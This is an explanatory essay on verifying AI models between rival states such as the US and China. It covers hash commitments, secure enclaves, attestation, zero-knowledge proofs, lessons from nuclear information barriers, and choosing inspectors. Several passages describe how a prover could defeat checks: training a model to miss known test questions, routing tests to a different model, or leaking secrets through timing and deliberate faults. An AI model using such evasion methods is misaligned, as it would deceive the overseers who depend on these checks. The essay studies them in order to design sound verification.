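# Trusted intermediaries, escrow and need-to-know checks for verifying AI models

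## The problem an intermediary solves, and the terms needed to follow it

Verification means gathering evidence that someone keeps to a rule they have accepted. In artificial intelligence, the rule might limit a model's knowledge of weapons, or require a developer to give the public the same model it showed to a regulator. The prover is the party whose model is examined, and the verifier is the party that wants the evidence. If the two distrust each other, neither will open its files to the other. They may instead use an intermediary, a person, organisation or machine that sees the secret material and reports only what both sides agreed it should report, often just a pass or fail.

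*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) gives commercial and strategic reasons why governments and firms want such evidence. A company that can show its products obey the law may win more customers, and a state may want credible evidence that a rival's civilian computers are not doing military work. A safety rule for a whole industry also needs checking, since a firm that could break it unnoticed would gain an advantage over firms that obeyed. Yet the same firms and states have strong reasons to hide what an examiner would need to see. Companies fear losing the insights behind their lead, and states fear that a rival will find weaknesses in their industrial or military systems. Harack concludes that checking compliance with AI rules, like arms control, is possible but far from trivial.

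### What each side has to hide

The prover's most valuable secret is usually the model's weights, the numbers (often hundreds of billions of them) that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an answer. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the owner's knowledge and retrain it to remove its safeguards, and the owner cannot recall the copy. Training code and training data are sensitive too. The code contains techniques that may have taken years and a great deal of computing to find, and the data may include private records or show a rival how to build a similar model.

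The verifier also has secrets to protect, including its test questions. A test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon may have to contain knowledge of biological weapons, as Harack notes, so giving the prover the questions shares the knowledge the rule is meant to keep from spreading. A prover that knows the questions can also train its model to pass the test while defeating its purpose. Because a low score is the good result on a weapons test, the prover would train the model to get those particular questions wrong and leave the rest of its weapons knowledge intact.

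### State A and State B

In a hypothetical example, State B runs a large model that the public can use. It has entered the model in a register under an agreement with State A. State B claims that the model it serves is the registered one, and that this model scored below an agreed limit (say, 20 correct answers out of 100) on a secret test of weapons knowledge that State A wrote. State A wants to check both claims.

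The obvious ways for State A to check State B's model all fail. If State B sends its weights to State A, State A has a copy of the model. If State A sends its questions to State B, State B learns whatever they reveal about weapons and can train its model against them. State A could instead question the model through its public interface, the "black box" access that, according to Harack, developers generally give outside evaluators today. This protects the weights, but State B's servers receive every question, and State A cannot tell which model is answering. State B might recognise the test and route it to a weaker model. Finally, State B could run the test itself and announce the score, but State A would have to give up its questions and take State B's word for the result.

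A working check must show that the weights serving the public match those in the register, and that the reported score came from the test State A wrote. It must do this without revealing anything to State A about the weights beyond the result, or anything to State B about the questions.

### People, sealed machines and proofs

A team of inspectors whom both states accept could look at the weights and the questions and report the result. Inspectors notice things nobody told them to look for, which is an advantage when the prover may be cheating in an unforeseen way. But they also remember what they saw, and either side might bribe or threaten them. Finding people or bodies that both states would accept is also a political problem.

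A sealed machine could do the same job by running an agreed program on the two sets of secrets, printing the result and erasing everything else. Harack prefers code to human inspectors because programmers can write it to keep and transmit nothing beyond what the job requires. Both sides can also read all of the code beforehand, whereas nobody can check what a human inspector remembers. The argument is good for software, but it does not cover the chips the software runs on, which somebody has to manufacture, house and guard.

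The remaining option is to replace the examiner with a mathematical proof. State B would do the computation itself and attach a proof that the answer is right, so no outsider would handle the weights. For large models, the main obstacle is the amount of computation needed to produce such proofs. In practice, the approaches are combined. People inspect the machine, the machine processes the secrets, and cryptography ties its output to the registered model.

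### Commitments, enclaves, attestation and zero-knowledge proofs

A hash commitment is a short fingerprint of some data that its owner publishes now, so that an examiner can later confirm that the data has not changed. As a toy example, suppose State B's model consists of three weights: 4, 1 and 7. State B writes them as the number 417, squares it to get 173,889, divides by 1,009 and publishes the remainder, 341. A year later it presents its weights to an examiner, who repeats the calculation. If State B has changed the last weight to 8, the remainder is 167 instead of 341, so the examiner can tell that the weights have changed.

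The toy fails in two instructive ways. State A could try all thousand possible models and would find that only 417 and 592 give a remainder of 341, so the fingerprint very nearly gives the weights away. And State B could swap in the model with weights 5, 9 and 2 without anyone noticing, because it has the same fingerprint. Real systems use a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into one of 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs (roughly 10⁷⁷). Its designers aimed to make it infeasible to find two files with the same output. To defeat guessing, the owner also picks a long random number *r*, places it in front of the weights *w*, and publishes

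*c* = *H*(*r* ‖ *w*),

where *H* is the hash function and ‖ means "followed by". To open the commitment the owner gives *r* and *w* to the examiner, who recomputes *c*.

State A can also use a commitment. If it commits to its questions and answer key before the check begins, State B can later have the examiner confirm that State A did not rewrite the test to force a failure. A commitment shows only that the committed item has not changed. State B could register one model and serve the public another, and the fingerprint in the register would still be valid.

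A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a part of a computer whose hardware keeps its contents hidden from the machine's operator. The operator of an ordinary server can read everything in its memory. An enclave prevents this, so State B's weights and State A's questions could be processed together inside one without either state seeing the other's material. The industry calls this confidential computing, and Harack lists Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips among the hardware that offers it. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI developer Anthropic have used this kind of technology in a demonstration that kept each side's data hidden from the other.

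Remote attestation is a signed statement by a chip about which software it is running. The chip computes a hash of the program it has loaded and signs that hash with a secret key held inside it. State A checks the signature, then compares the hash with that of the program both sides approved. The key and the fixed logic that uses it are called the hardware root of trust, because all of the chip's attestations depend on them. A thief who extracts the key can sign false statements that look genuine. The trusted computing base is the wider set of hardware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. A smaller base leaves the two states less to inspect and dispute.

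A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The standard illustration uses a red ball, a green ball and a friend who cannot tell red from green. You want to convince the friend that the balls differ in colour without revealing which is which. The friend holds the balls behind their back, either swaps them or leaves them alone, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. You can answer correctly every time if the balls differ, but you could only guess if they were identical. The chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is one in 2²⁰, which is less than one in a million.

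Applied to a model, the statement might be "the weights behind commitment *c*, given these questions, score below 20". In the ordinary form of such a proof, the prover carries out the computation, so State B would need State A's questions to run the model on them. The proof therefore keeps the prover's weights secret but not the verifier's questions, unless the two sides add something else.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report by Harack and colleagues, describes one way to fit the pieces together. The prover runs its computations on hardware that issues commitments as it runs, in a way the verifier finds credible. Later the prover brings its data to a neutral data centre, a highly secure facility that both sides oversee. Checking the data against the commitments there shows whether it is the true data. The verifier's tests run on it in private, and only the results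 leave the building. In the invented case, State B's serving computers would issue the commitments, and State A's questions would never reach State B.

Harack thinks a system this elaborate is needed because a great power might attack it. He judges today's confidential computing probably good enough for commercial models and other work of low or medium sensitivity, and thinks regulators and companies could use it at scale now. But its makers did not design it to withstand a great power, and he would not count on it if the United States or China tried hard to break it. He estimates that a more complete and robust system would take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking.

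### The diplomatic position in late 2026

Much of this work is written with the United States and China in mind. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch at their first attempt at talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. Washington sent technical experts, while Beijing's delegation included political and foreign-policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China seemed to treat the talks partly as a way to steady the wider relationship, much like earlier climate talks, while the American side treated them as a specialised channel for managing risk. Verification would need technical people from both countries.

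When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, China announced a new government-to-government dialogue on AI as a formal outcome. The US had issued no parallel statement when Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* appeared, but it confirmed the dialogue in September. Early that month, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported plans for the first official US-China talks devoted exclusively to AI since Trump returned to office. At the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments put the arrangement in writing.

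The Chinese and American texts are nearly identical. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the Chinese position, which has two items: a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American fact sheet alongside a statement from China's State Council. The fact sheet has the same two items and differs mainly in calling AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term. This wording commits the governments to talk and to set up a way of warning each other, but gives neither a right to test or inspect the other's models or to receive evidence about them.

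November added little that an inspector could use. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the next summit that the dialogue would include sharing methods of testing models. Sharing methods is useful groundwork, but it falls well short of examining each other's models, and neither side could share its most sensitive test questions. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements about the incident channel did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

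At the summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi wanted humans to keep control of AI, while Trump objected that rules might slow innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed on one substantive rule, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. His account, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), includes no means of checking compliance, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the rule would work. The rule would be hard to verify in any case, because a model's weights contain no record of whether an officer approved a strike.

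As of early December 2026, the two governments had not made public any agreement that provides for the kind of check State A wants. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Proposals from outside government go much further. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted an international agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research. The agreement relies on verification because the parties do not trust each other. On 28 July 2026, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing the frontier of automated AI development. Those tools would have to include a way for each country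 to check that the other was also holding back.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct treatment of the bilateral problem. It came from the Safe AI Forum on 24 November 2026 and has Chinese and Western co-authors. Shih and colleagues start from past cooperation between the two countries, ask how a broad governance goal can become a concrete, checkable claim, and divide the ways of checking it into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. These correspond roughly to people, proofs and machines, although "infrastructure" suggests something broader than a single sealed computer. Shih and colleagues regard the approaches as complementary. They also say that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research and testing, and involvement from public authorities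 and industry.

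## Deciding what the intermediary checks and what it may report

Before anyone can check a promise that "the model is safe", the two states have to replace it with a statement that is plainly true or false, because they may disagree about what counts as safe and even about which model is meant. *CIVET a Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology* (Sastre, 1988), a Brookhaven National Laboratory proposal for nuclear inspections, gives the example "there are no more than 7 nuclear warheads in this can".

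### From a promise to a checkable claim

A checkable claim has five parts: the object, the evidence about it, the test, the pass mark and the exact wording of the output. State B makes two claims, which need separate specifications.

| | The public gets the registered model | The registered model knows little about weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The weights on State B's public servers during an agreed month | The weights behind commitment *c* in the register |
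| Evidence | Commitments issued by the servers as they work, and the records behind a random sample of them | The weights, plus State A's committed questions and answer key |
| Test | Re-run the sampled requests on the registered weights | Put 100 questions to the model under agreed settings |
| Pass mark | All 3,000 sampled answers match | Fewer than 20 correct |
| Output | "Match", "No match" or "No result" | "Below 20", "20 or more" or "No result" |

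The figure of 3,000 comes from the arithmetic of sampling. If State B used a different model for a fraction *p* of its requests, a random sample of *n* requests would include at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Cankaya tabulates the results in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A sample of 300 has a 95% chance of exposing a substitution that affects 1% of requests, but only a 26% chance if it affects 0.1%. Reaching 95% in the second case takes a sample of 3,000. The total number of requests hardly affects these chances, so State B's traffic can grow without requiring a larger sample.

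With a pass mark of 20, a model can pass or fail by luck, because its score depends partly on which questions are drawn. A model that could answer 15% of all the questions State A might have asked would reach 20 on a random hundred of them about one time in ten, and a model that could answer 25% would score below 20 about as often. Using more questions would reduce both errors. If every question offered four possible answers, a model that knew nothing would score about 25 by guessing, and fail. The agreed settings should also cover whether the model may use tools such as web search, which could raise its score.

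Some promises are easier to turn into checks than others. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* suggests claims such as "these chips only run finished models and never train new ones", or "this training run follows the agreed code and data". Cankaya regards checking whether a model is on an approved list as unambiguous, whereas deciding whether its outputs show a forbidden use takes judgement. Sastre expected a similar difficulty with warheads, because the computer would need an exact definition of a warhead and rules for inconclusive readings. He thought this would be the most delicate part of the design.

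### Information barriers for nuclear warheads

An information barrier is a device that measures something secret and displays only an agreed result. Arms-control researchers developed the idea because the best measurements of a warhead would also reveal how to build one. The Non-Proliferation Treaty adds a legal reason for secrecy, since it forbids nuclear-armed states to help others acquire nuclear weapons, and revealing design data could help them do so.

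Sastre began with a deliberately unrealistic inspector, who examines a vehicle completely, tells colleagues only whether it holds contraband, and then forgets everything. He proposed replacing this inspector with a nearly obsolete personal computer that had no hard disk or other permanent memory. Each measurement would take a fixed time, and the screen would show as little as possible. Inspectors could not freely choose where to place the detector.

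His custody rules were based on what each side stood to lose. If the inspectors discovered a few days late that the host had cheated, little harm would follow, but a leaked weapon design would do immediate and permanent harm. The host therefore controlled the machine before the measurement and could take it apart to look for hidden transmitters. Afterwards, the inspectors took the machine home under both countries' seals and dismantled it to look for tampering. They also kept the disks to compare the software with their own copy.

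Brookhaven built a version of CIVET in the early 1990s. It used a germanium detector to record the energies of gamma rays, which depend on the material emitting them, and gave the inspector a simple go or no-go result. *Study of the CIVET Design of a Trusted Processor for Non-intrusive Measurements* (Vanier, Zuhoski and colleagues, 2001) describes how the two sides could authenticate it, meaning check that it did only what they had agreed. Each side would compile the program separately, and they would compare the results byte by byte. The inspectors also supplied a memory card of error-detection codes, and the processor stopped if any instruction failed to match them.

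The Russian experts who reviewed the design with Brookhaven listed many ways to defeat such a system. Someone could disguise a memory chip as a capacitor, hide a radioactive source behind a wall, or write software that gives a false result when it detects a particular radioactive label on the container. According to *Building a dedicated information barrier system for warhead and sensitive item verification*, American teams used CIVET on warheads and their components in several exercises and demonstrations.

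Sandia National Laboratories took a different approach with the Trusted Radiation Identification System, or TRIS, which compared an item with a stored template, a recording of the radiation from an item of the declared type. Seager, Mitchell and colleagues (2001), in *Trusted Radiation Identification System*, give the procedure. TRIS reduced each gamma-ray spectrum to 17 numbers and calculated a reduced chi-square, roughly the average squared difference from the template in units of the expected error. A value below 4 confirmed the item, so the typical difference could be up to about twice the expected error. (Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020), in *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, count 16 numbers and call it remarkable that so few suffice.)

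TRIS showed the inspector only fixed messages on a four-line display. It had two processors separated by a steel plate. One handled the secret spectrum, and once measurement began it could send the other only numbered message codes. To check the software, the inspector typed a key, and TRIS returned a hash that depended on both the key and the software. An identical machine with known software had to give the same hash. A scan of the steel case revealed any holes and confirmed the unique crystal pattern in its welds. To stop anyone swapping the template, TRIS signed it with a key made from two random numbers, one from each side.

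Even so, the inspectors could not check everything. In *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System*, Merkle, Weber and colleagues (2010) report that the instrument that sorted the gamma rays by energy sat outside the protected case, and that one chip held data the software check did not cover. Their new version fixed both problems. Sandia was still redesigning the system in 2024. In *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)*, Hamel, Hammon and colleagues (2024) describe turning the circuit boards so that inspectors could X-ray them more easily.

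### The Trilateral Initiative and the UK-Norway work

From 1996 to 2002, the United States and Russia worked with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as an intermediary in the Trilateral Initiative. The initiative aimed to put surplus weapons plutonium under permanent monitoring without showing IAEA inspectors anything secret (Mayhew 2021, *Verification Is Possible*). The parties settled on three questions: whether a container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether there was more of it than an agreed minimum.

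The AVNG, the device built to answer them, showed a green light for yes and a red light for no. *Testing the AVNG* lists the criteria as the presence of plutonium, a mass above 2 kilograms, and less than one-tenth as much plutonium-240 as plutonium-239. The device used gamma rays to measure the ratio of the two isotopes and neutron counts to help determine the mass.

Authentication was harder to agree on than the measurements. If the IAEA supplied the equipment, the host would examine it by secret methods and might reject it without giving a reason, or never return it. If the host accepted it, the IAEA would then need assurance that nobody had altered it. The three parties agreed to design, build and test the equipment together, but the initiative ended before they finished.

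American and Russian laboratories continued the work, and in June 2009 the Russian nuclear laboratory VNIIEF demonstrated an AVNG at Sarov. *AVNG System Demonstration* describes a secure mode that showed only the lights and an open mode that displayed the full data for unclassified plutonium. Open mode let observers see the detectors working, but it could not by itself rule out a hidden trigger that changed the result in secure mode. *AVNG authentication features* describes two further safeguards, the inspectors' study of the design and the random order of measurements.

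Britain and Norway began designing an information barrier in 2007, the first time a nuclear-armed state and one without nuclear weapons had collaborated on such research. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes a germanium detector attached to a box with a green and a red light. The box deleted its data after each result. Before the equipment was used, inspectors could ask the host to swap parts and could take the removed ones away to examine. In a 2009 exercise, two prototypes identified the contents of a mock bomb, but it contained cobalt-60 rather than plutonium, and the teams did not practise authenticating equipment supplied by the host.

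The partners then adapted the device to plutonium and tested it at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, on samples of a few hundred grams. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that the partners also wrote the software in two programming languages to see which was easier to authenticate. They still called the device a research tool.

### Why none became a routine treaty tool

The Trilateral Initiative ended for political reasons. Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project, recalls in *The Trilateral Initiative* that a separate plutonium agreement in 2000 drew attention away from it and that the Bush and Putin administrations then halted it. They declared it a success and left states to negotiate their own agreements with the IAEA. According to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014), those negotiations never took place. Cost does not seem to have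 been decisive, since one unofficial estimate put it at only $10 million a year.

The working group's final report found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from doing the job, yet at the 2014 seminar Shea himself listed authentication among the unresolved issues. In *Disarmament Verification Via Intrinsically Safeguarded Information*, Padilla also says the crux of the problem is the difficulty of building an electronic barrier that both sides can authenticate. This difficulty is one reason researchers later looked for zero-knowledge measurements of warheads. Cankaya goes further, writing that after three decades researchers have failed to build mutually trusted electronics more complex than extremely minimal chips.

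Template systems also have an initialisation problem. If the host supplies a fake warhead when the template is made, every later fake of the same kind will pass. State B could likewise have registered a decoy model, so State A needs the first claim in the table as well as the second.

### A budget for what the answers disclose

An answer with *k* possible values carries at most log₂ *k* bits of information, so a yes or no carries at most 1 bit. Cankaya cites an AI examiner that can reply only True, False, Unsure or Error, so each of its replies carries at most 2 bits. After *n* answers, State A has seen one of at most *k*ⁿ possible sequences, so it has learned at most *n* log₂ *k* bits. A thousand four-valued answers can disclose at most 2,000 bits, or 250 bytes.

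A model with 500 billion 16-bit weights occupies 8 trillion bits, so copying it in this way would take 4 trillion answers. But 250 bytes can hold a couple of English sentences, enough to describe a training technique. Encryption keys are even easier to leak, because a typical key has only 256 bits. 128 four-valued answers could reveal one and let State A decrypt any encrypted copy of the weights it had already stolen.

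Honest checks disclose much less than the maximum. If State A is already 99% sure that State B will pass, the result gives it only about 0.08 bits of information on average. But a single bit can be valuable if it reveals whether State B uses a particular secret method. The states therefore need to agree on which questions the intermediary may answer and how many.

A single verdict on whether all 3,000 sampled requests matched carries only 1 bit, much less than a separate report on each request. If some don't match, however, State A will want to know where the problem is. Cankaya would allow the report to identify the suspicious records by their hashes, and picking out one record in a million takes about 20 bits.

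Adaptive questions, each chosen in light of the previous answer, cannot reveal more than the maximum, but they make it much easier to reach. The AVNG had a fixed limit, so it revealed only whether a container held more than 2 kilograms. If inspectors could change the limit after each measurement, they could start at 5 kilograms, raise or lower the limit depending on the light, and keep halving the range. Ten answers would determine any mass between 0 and 10 kilograms to within 10 grams. In the same way, seven answers would reveal State B's exact score out of 100. State A should therefore have to fix its questions and pass mark before the first run, and every repeat should count against the budget.

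Timing can carry information too. A device that can choose among 1,024 distinguishable moments to release its answer can add up to 10 bits to a 1-bit verdict. Sastre's fixed measurement time guarded against this. In Cankaya's design, the prover controls a relay that forwards the result in batches or at random times. The verifier gets a copy of what the relay sent, so it can confirm that the prover did not alter the message.

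Deliberate faults are harder to prevent. Cankaya has each side run the check on its own computer and releases a result only if the computers agree. State A's computer has access to State B's secrets during the check, so a malicious computer could block the release by deliberately giving a wrong answer. The missing result would then signal something about those secrets. Cankaya counts each such fault as one leaked bit and wants the states to agree on a maximum fault rate and investigate if it is exceeded.

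Counting one bit per fault may underestimate the leak, because the choice of which checks to spoil also carries information. If up to five faults are allowed in a thousand checks, there are about 8 trillion possible patterns of faults. Choosing among them could leak about 43 bits, a sixth of a 256-bit encryption key.

Cankaya thinks that there is practically no tolerance for leaks to the verifier and that even a few bits could matter. He leaves open how much leakage, if any, two states would accept.

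### Open code and secret questions

Both states need to read the program that runs the check. State B wants to be sure that the program releases only the verdict, and State A wants to be sure that it does not pass every model. Cankaya proposes that a small, simple device confirm that both sides have signed the program before a more powerful computer runs it. *Verification for International AI Governance* lists making the infrastructure transparent while keeping the test content secret among its best practices.

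State A's questions stay secret, so State B has to let its model answer questions that State B hasn't seen. State A could misuse this by asking about a confidential document instead of weapons, and setting the answer key so that the verdict reveals whether State B trained the model on that document. If the program releases only one verdict for the whole test, State A learns at most 1 bit this way.

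Even with a limit on disclosure, the test could be unfair. State A could force a failure by filling the test with school chemistry before committing to it. To prevent this, the intermediary could compare a random sample of the questions with an agreed description of the subject. That would require examiners whom State A trusts with weapons knowledge, or software that can judge the questions.

If State B can read the program's code, it can also train the model to phrase correct answers so that the program marks them wrong. Cankaya proposes keeping the committed records and checking them again later with better software, so that a cheater has to anticipate future methods too. Both states would have to approve the new program, and its results would use up more of the budget.

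### What a narrow test can miss

The most serious objection to a pass-or-fail result is that it may be correct and still miss the violation that matters. The Trilateral negotiators knowingly accepted this limitation. Shea describes four levels of ambition, from monitoring only unclassified material to tracking warheads from the moment they leave their missiles. The parties chose the second level, which covered classified forms of plutonium without establishing that they came from warheads. Confirming that an item was a warhead would have raised far greater security concerns.

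Their choice suited the aim of keeping surplus plutonium out of weapons, since it does not matter for that aim whether a container holds a warhead or a lump of metal. A treaty limiting the number of warheads would need further checks, because the host could get green lights by presenting spare plutonium and keep its warheads.

State B's test has a similar gap. Its model could score below 20 on State A's questions and still help with a kind of weapon the questions did not cover. State B could also retrain the model privately after the check, or run a second, unregistered model. Even an accurate result would not show how people use the model. According to Cankaya, the hardest violation to detect is the secret use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose.

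State A can narrow the gap by drawing fresh questions from a large secret collection and by checking several claims together. The wording of the output also helps, because "Below 20" is harder to mistake for a general assurance than "Safe". But information barriers work best when inspectors also know something about the surroundings. In a British-Norwegian exercise in 2010, the host withheld details of the building and the containers, and the inspectors could not tell whether these might cause false readings on their radiation detector.

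Cankaya would go further and have the monitoring equipment commit to evidence of every computation, so that the intermediary could later look for many kinds of violation. This would catch more than a fixed test, but some of the searches would require judgement as well as simple comparison, and he asks readers whether he is attempting too much.

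## Choosing who does the checking

Even an automatic test needs people to approve the program, guard the machine and vouch for the result, and some searches also need a person's judgement. Six kinds of examiner could do this work for State A and State B: inspectors from the rival state, a body the two states run together, an international agency, a third state, a national AI safety institute or a private auditor. But the people who know most about advanced models mostly work for companies or governments with a stake in the result, and few people without a stake have trained such a model.

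### Rival inspectors and joint bodies

*Verification for International AI Governance* distinguishes direct verification, in which a state or a central international institution examines another state's activities itself, from indirect verification, which goes through a body such as a domestic regulator. Civil aviation, shipping and finance use forms of indirect verification, in which an international organisation judges whether each country has put the agreed standards into its own law. Verifiers will probably prefer direct checks because the information is more reliable, while provers will probably prefer indirect checks because they make it easier to protect their most valuable secrets. The paper takes no side on this, or on whether an international institution is desirable. It says institutions are most valuable when three or more states have to follow a complicated procedure, so two states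 might manage without one.

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, a 2026 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, makes the plainest case for direct checking. It proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's AI companies, with read-only access to messages, work logs, code and records of computer use. They could question staff and have AI agents search the files for violations. The commentary addresses the worry about trade secrets by arguing that these leak anyway, because employees change jobs and publish research, and spies and hackers can get much of the rest.

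This reply is weaker than it looks, because a rival that steals secrets piecemeal must spend time doing so and cannot be sure what it has missed. A standing right to read the code would remove both problems. The commentary also cites the American and Russian inspectors who counted warheads at each other's bases. But under New START, the last treaty of that kind, the host could cover the warheads, so inspectors counted objects without seeing a design. An AI company's work logs are much closer to the design itself. Direct inspection also depends on good relations. New START inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, and Russia suspended the treaty in 2023 before they had resumed.

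Inspectors from a rival country are better suited to checking facts that reveal little sensitive information. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher and Thiergart (2024) also start from the United States and China checking each other. They observe that more physical access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras straight away, while most of the methods in their survey need years of research.

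The draft treaty in a later MIRI proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), adds a technical body overseen by an executive council. The council initially consists of the United States and China, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions. If the council approves an inspection of a suspected site, the host must give access within 24 hours. Both the inspected state and the state that requested the inspection must approve the inspectors.

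Two of the draft's rules would cause problems for State A. The council approves these inspections by consensus, so while it has only two members, the state under suspicion can block an inspection of itself. The technical body must also pass everything it receives to both governments unfiltered. The inspectors are the only filter, because they are supposed to report only what is relevant to the agreement. Any secret they write down could reach the rival government.

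The RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) puts more emphasis on joint control of equipment. It describes six largely independent layers of checks. Three use hardware, and three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. The layers that rely on people need the least preparation, but it is unclear how well they would work. Both sides would vet the monitoring devices and physically secure the small computer clusters that analyse the data. The paper also suggests requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Even with joint control of the equipment, the states would still have to decide who should employ the inspectors.

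### How existing inspectorates are built

The IAEA, the intermediary in the Trilateral Initiative, does most of its inspecting in states without nuclear weapons. Its standard agreement with them, INFCIRC/153, requires "every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets", and Scher and colleagues note that staff who leak face criminal penalties. The agreement also requires the agency to get a state's consent for each inspector it assigns there, and the state can withdraw that consent later. If repeated refusals obstruct the work, the agency's director can only refer the matter to its governing board. In September 2023, according to the agency, Iran withdrew its consent for about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors in the country.

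The United States and China, as recognised nuclear powers, have no obligation under the Non-Proliferation Treaty to accept such inspections. They admit the IAEA only to civilian sites they have volunteered. An "IAEA for AI" would have to begin with these two states, on which the IAEA itself places the fewest demands. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) also notes that the agency cannot compel a sovereign state to do anything.

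An international AI agency would also take time to set up. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), states agreed on INFCIRC/153 thirteen years after the IAEA was founded. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an estimate that comparable AI institutions could take "years or decades". Some advocates are more hopeful. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a proposal for the United States and China to negotiate a first version of a United Nations AI agency by 2028.

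The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is a closer model for AI companies because it inspects private factories. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes how members declare what they make and inspectors visit sites and take samples. When inspectors analyse a sample on site, they can run the instrument in a "blinded" mode that searches only for chemicals relevant to the treaty, so the factory's other products stay secret. This information barrier is in routine use, although it protects commercial secrets.

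The Chemical Weapons Convention also limits the host's veto over inspectors. A state has 30 days to reject names on the OPCW's list and can still object to someone later. But once the OPCW has announced an inspection, the state cannot remove anyone from that team, so it has to object to people before it knows which site they will visit.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can request a surprise "challenge" inspection anywhere on another member's territory. It goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. The nuclear test-ban treaty instead requires 30 votes from a council of 51 to approve an on-site inspection. Both rules make an inspection easier to obtain than the consensus rule in MIRI's draft. Even so, no state requested a challenge inspection in the chemical convention's first 25 years. The host can also wait up to 108 hours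 after inspectors arrive in the country before letting them into the site. Inspectors may still find traces of a nerve agent after that delay, but State B could delete a model in minutes.

Commercial secrecy can also prevent an inspectorate from being created. In the 1990s, the American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation*.

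The test-ban organisation in Vienna leaves it to member states to decide whether an event was a nuclear test. Its planned network of 337 stations and laboratories monitors for explosions and samples the air for radioactive particles, and all member states can have the data. The organisation therefore never has to accuse anyone, and no government has to trust its verdict. The data can be shared this widely because a recording of an earthquake reveals few secrets. State A and State B could share hash commitments or chip counts in the same way, but not weights or test questions. Monitoring can also begin before a treaty takes effect. The network operates even though the test ban has never entered into force, and the United States and China have signed but not ratified it.

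Brazil and Argentina came closest to creating a joint inspectorate run by rivals. Each had built a uranium enrichment plant outside international inspection, and in 1991 they founded the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), governed by two commissioners from each country. Each country's inspectors check the other's plants, so the inspectors know the technology and both countries have the same power over each other. The IAEA also inspects the plants, under an agreement with ABACC and the two countries, and draws its own conclusions. Brazil nevertheless keeps the centrifuges at its Resende plant behind panels, and in 2004 it agreed with the IAEA on a way to account for the uranium without inspectors fully seeing the machines.

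ABACC is an encouraging example of how a joint body can work, but it gives less reason to expect that the United States and China could set one up. Neither Brazil nor Argentina had nuclear weapons, and their presidents had spent years mending relations and visiting each other's nuclear plants before they created the agency.

### States without frontier laboratories

A third state might avoid the worst conflicts of interest. Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*, published in September 2026, makes this case for Australia. A country with leading AI companies could inspect them leniently, or use an inspection to spy on their rivals. Australia's models are far behind, so it has no leading company to favour and, on this argument, no advanced programme that stolen secrets could improve.

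The article also cites a diplomatic precedent from 1996, when Australia took the draft test-ban treaty directly to the United Nations General Assembly because a single state could block it in negotiations that required consensus. Australia now hosts 21 of the treaty's monitoring facilities, the third most of any country. It also has an office that handles nuclear and chemical verification, and a new AI Safety Institute with A$29.9 million over four years. Neither body has a mandate to verify AI agreements. The article recommends that the government fund a joint research programme, and suggests using some of Australia's 160 data centres for trials, such as testing whether patterns of electricity use reveal that a computer is training a model.

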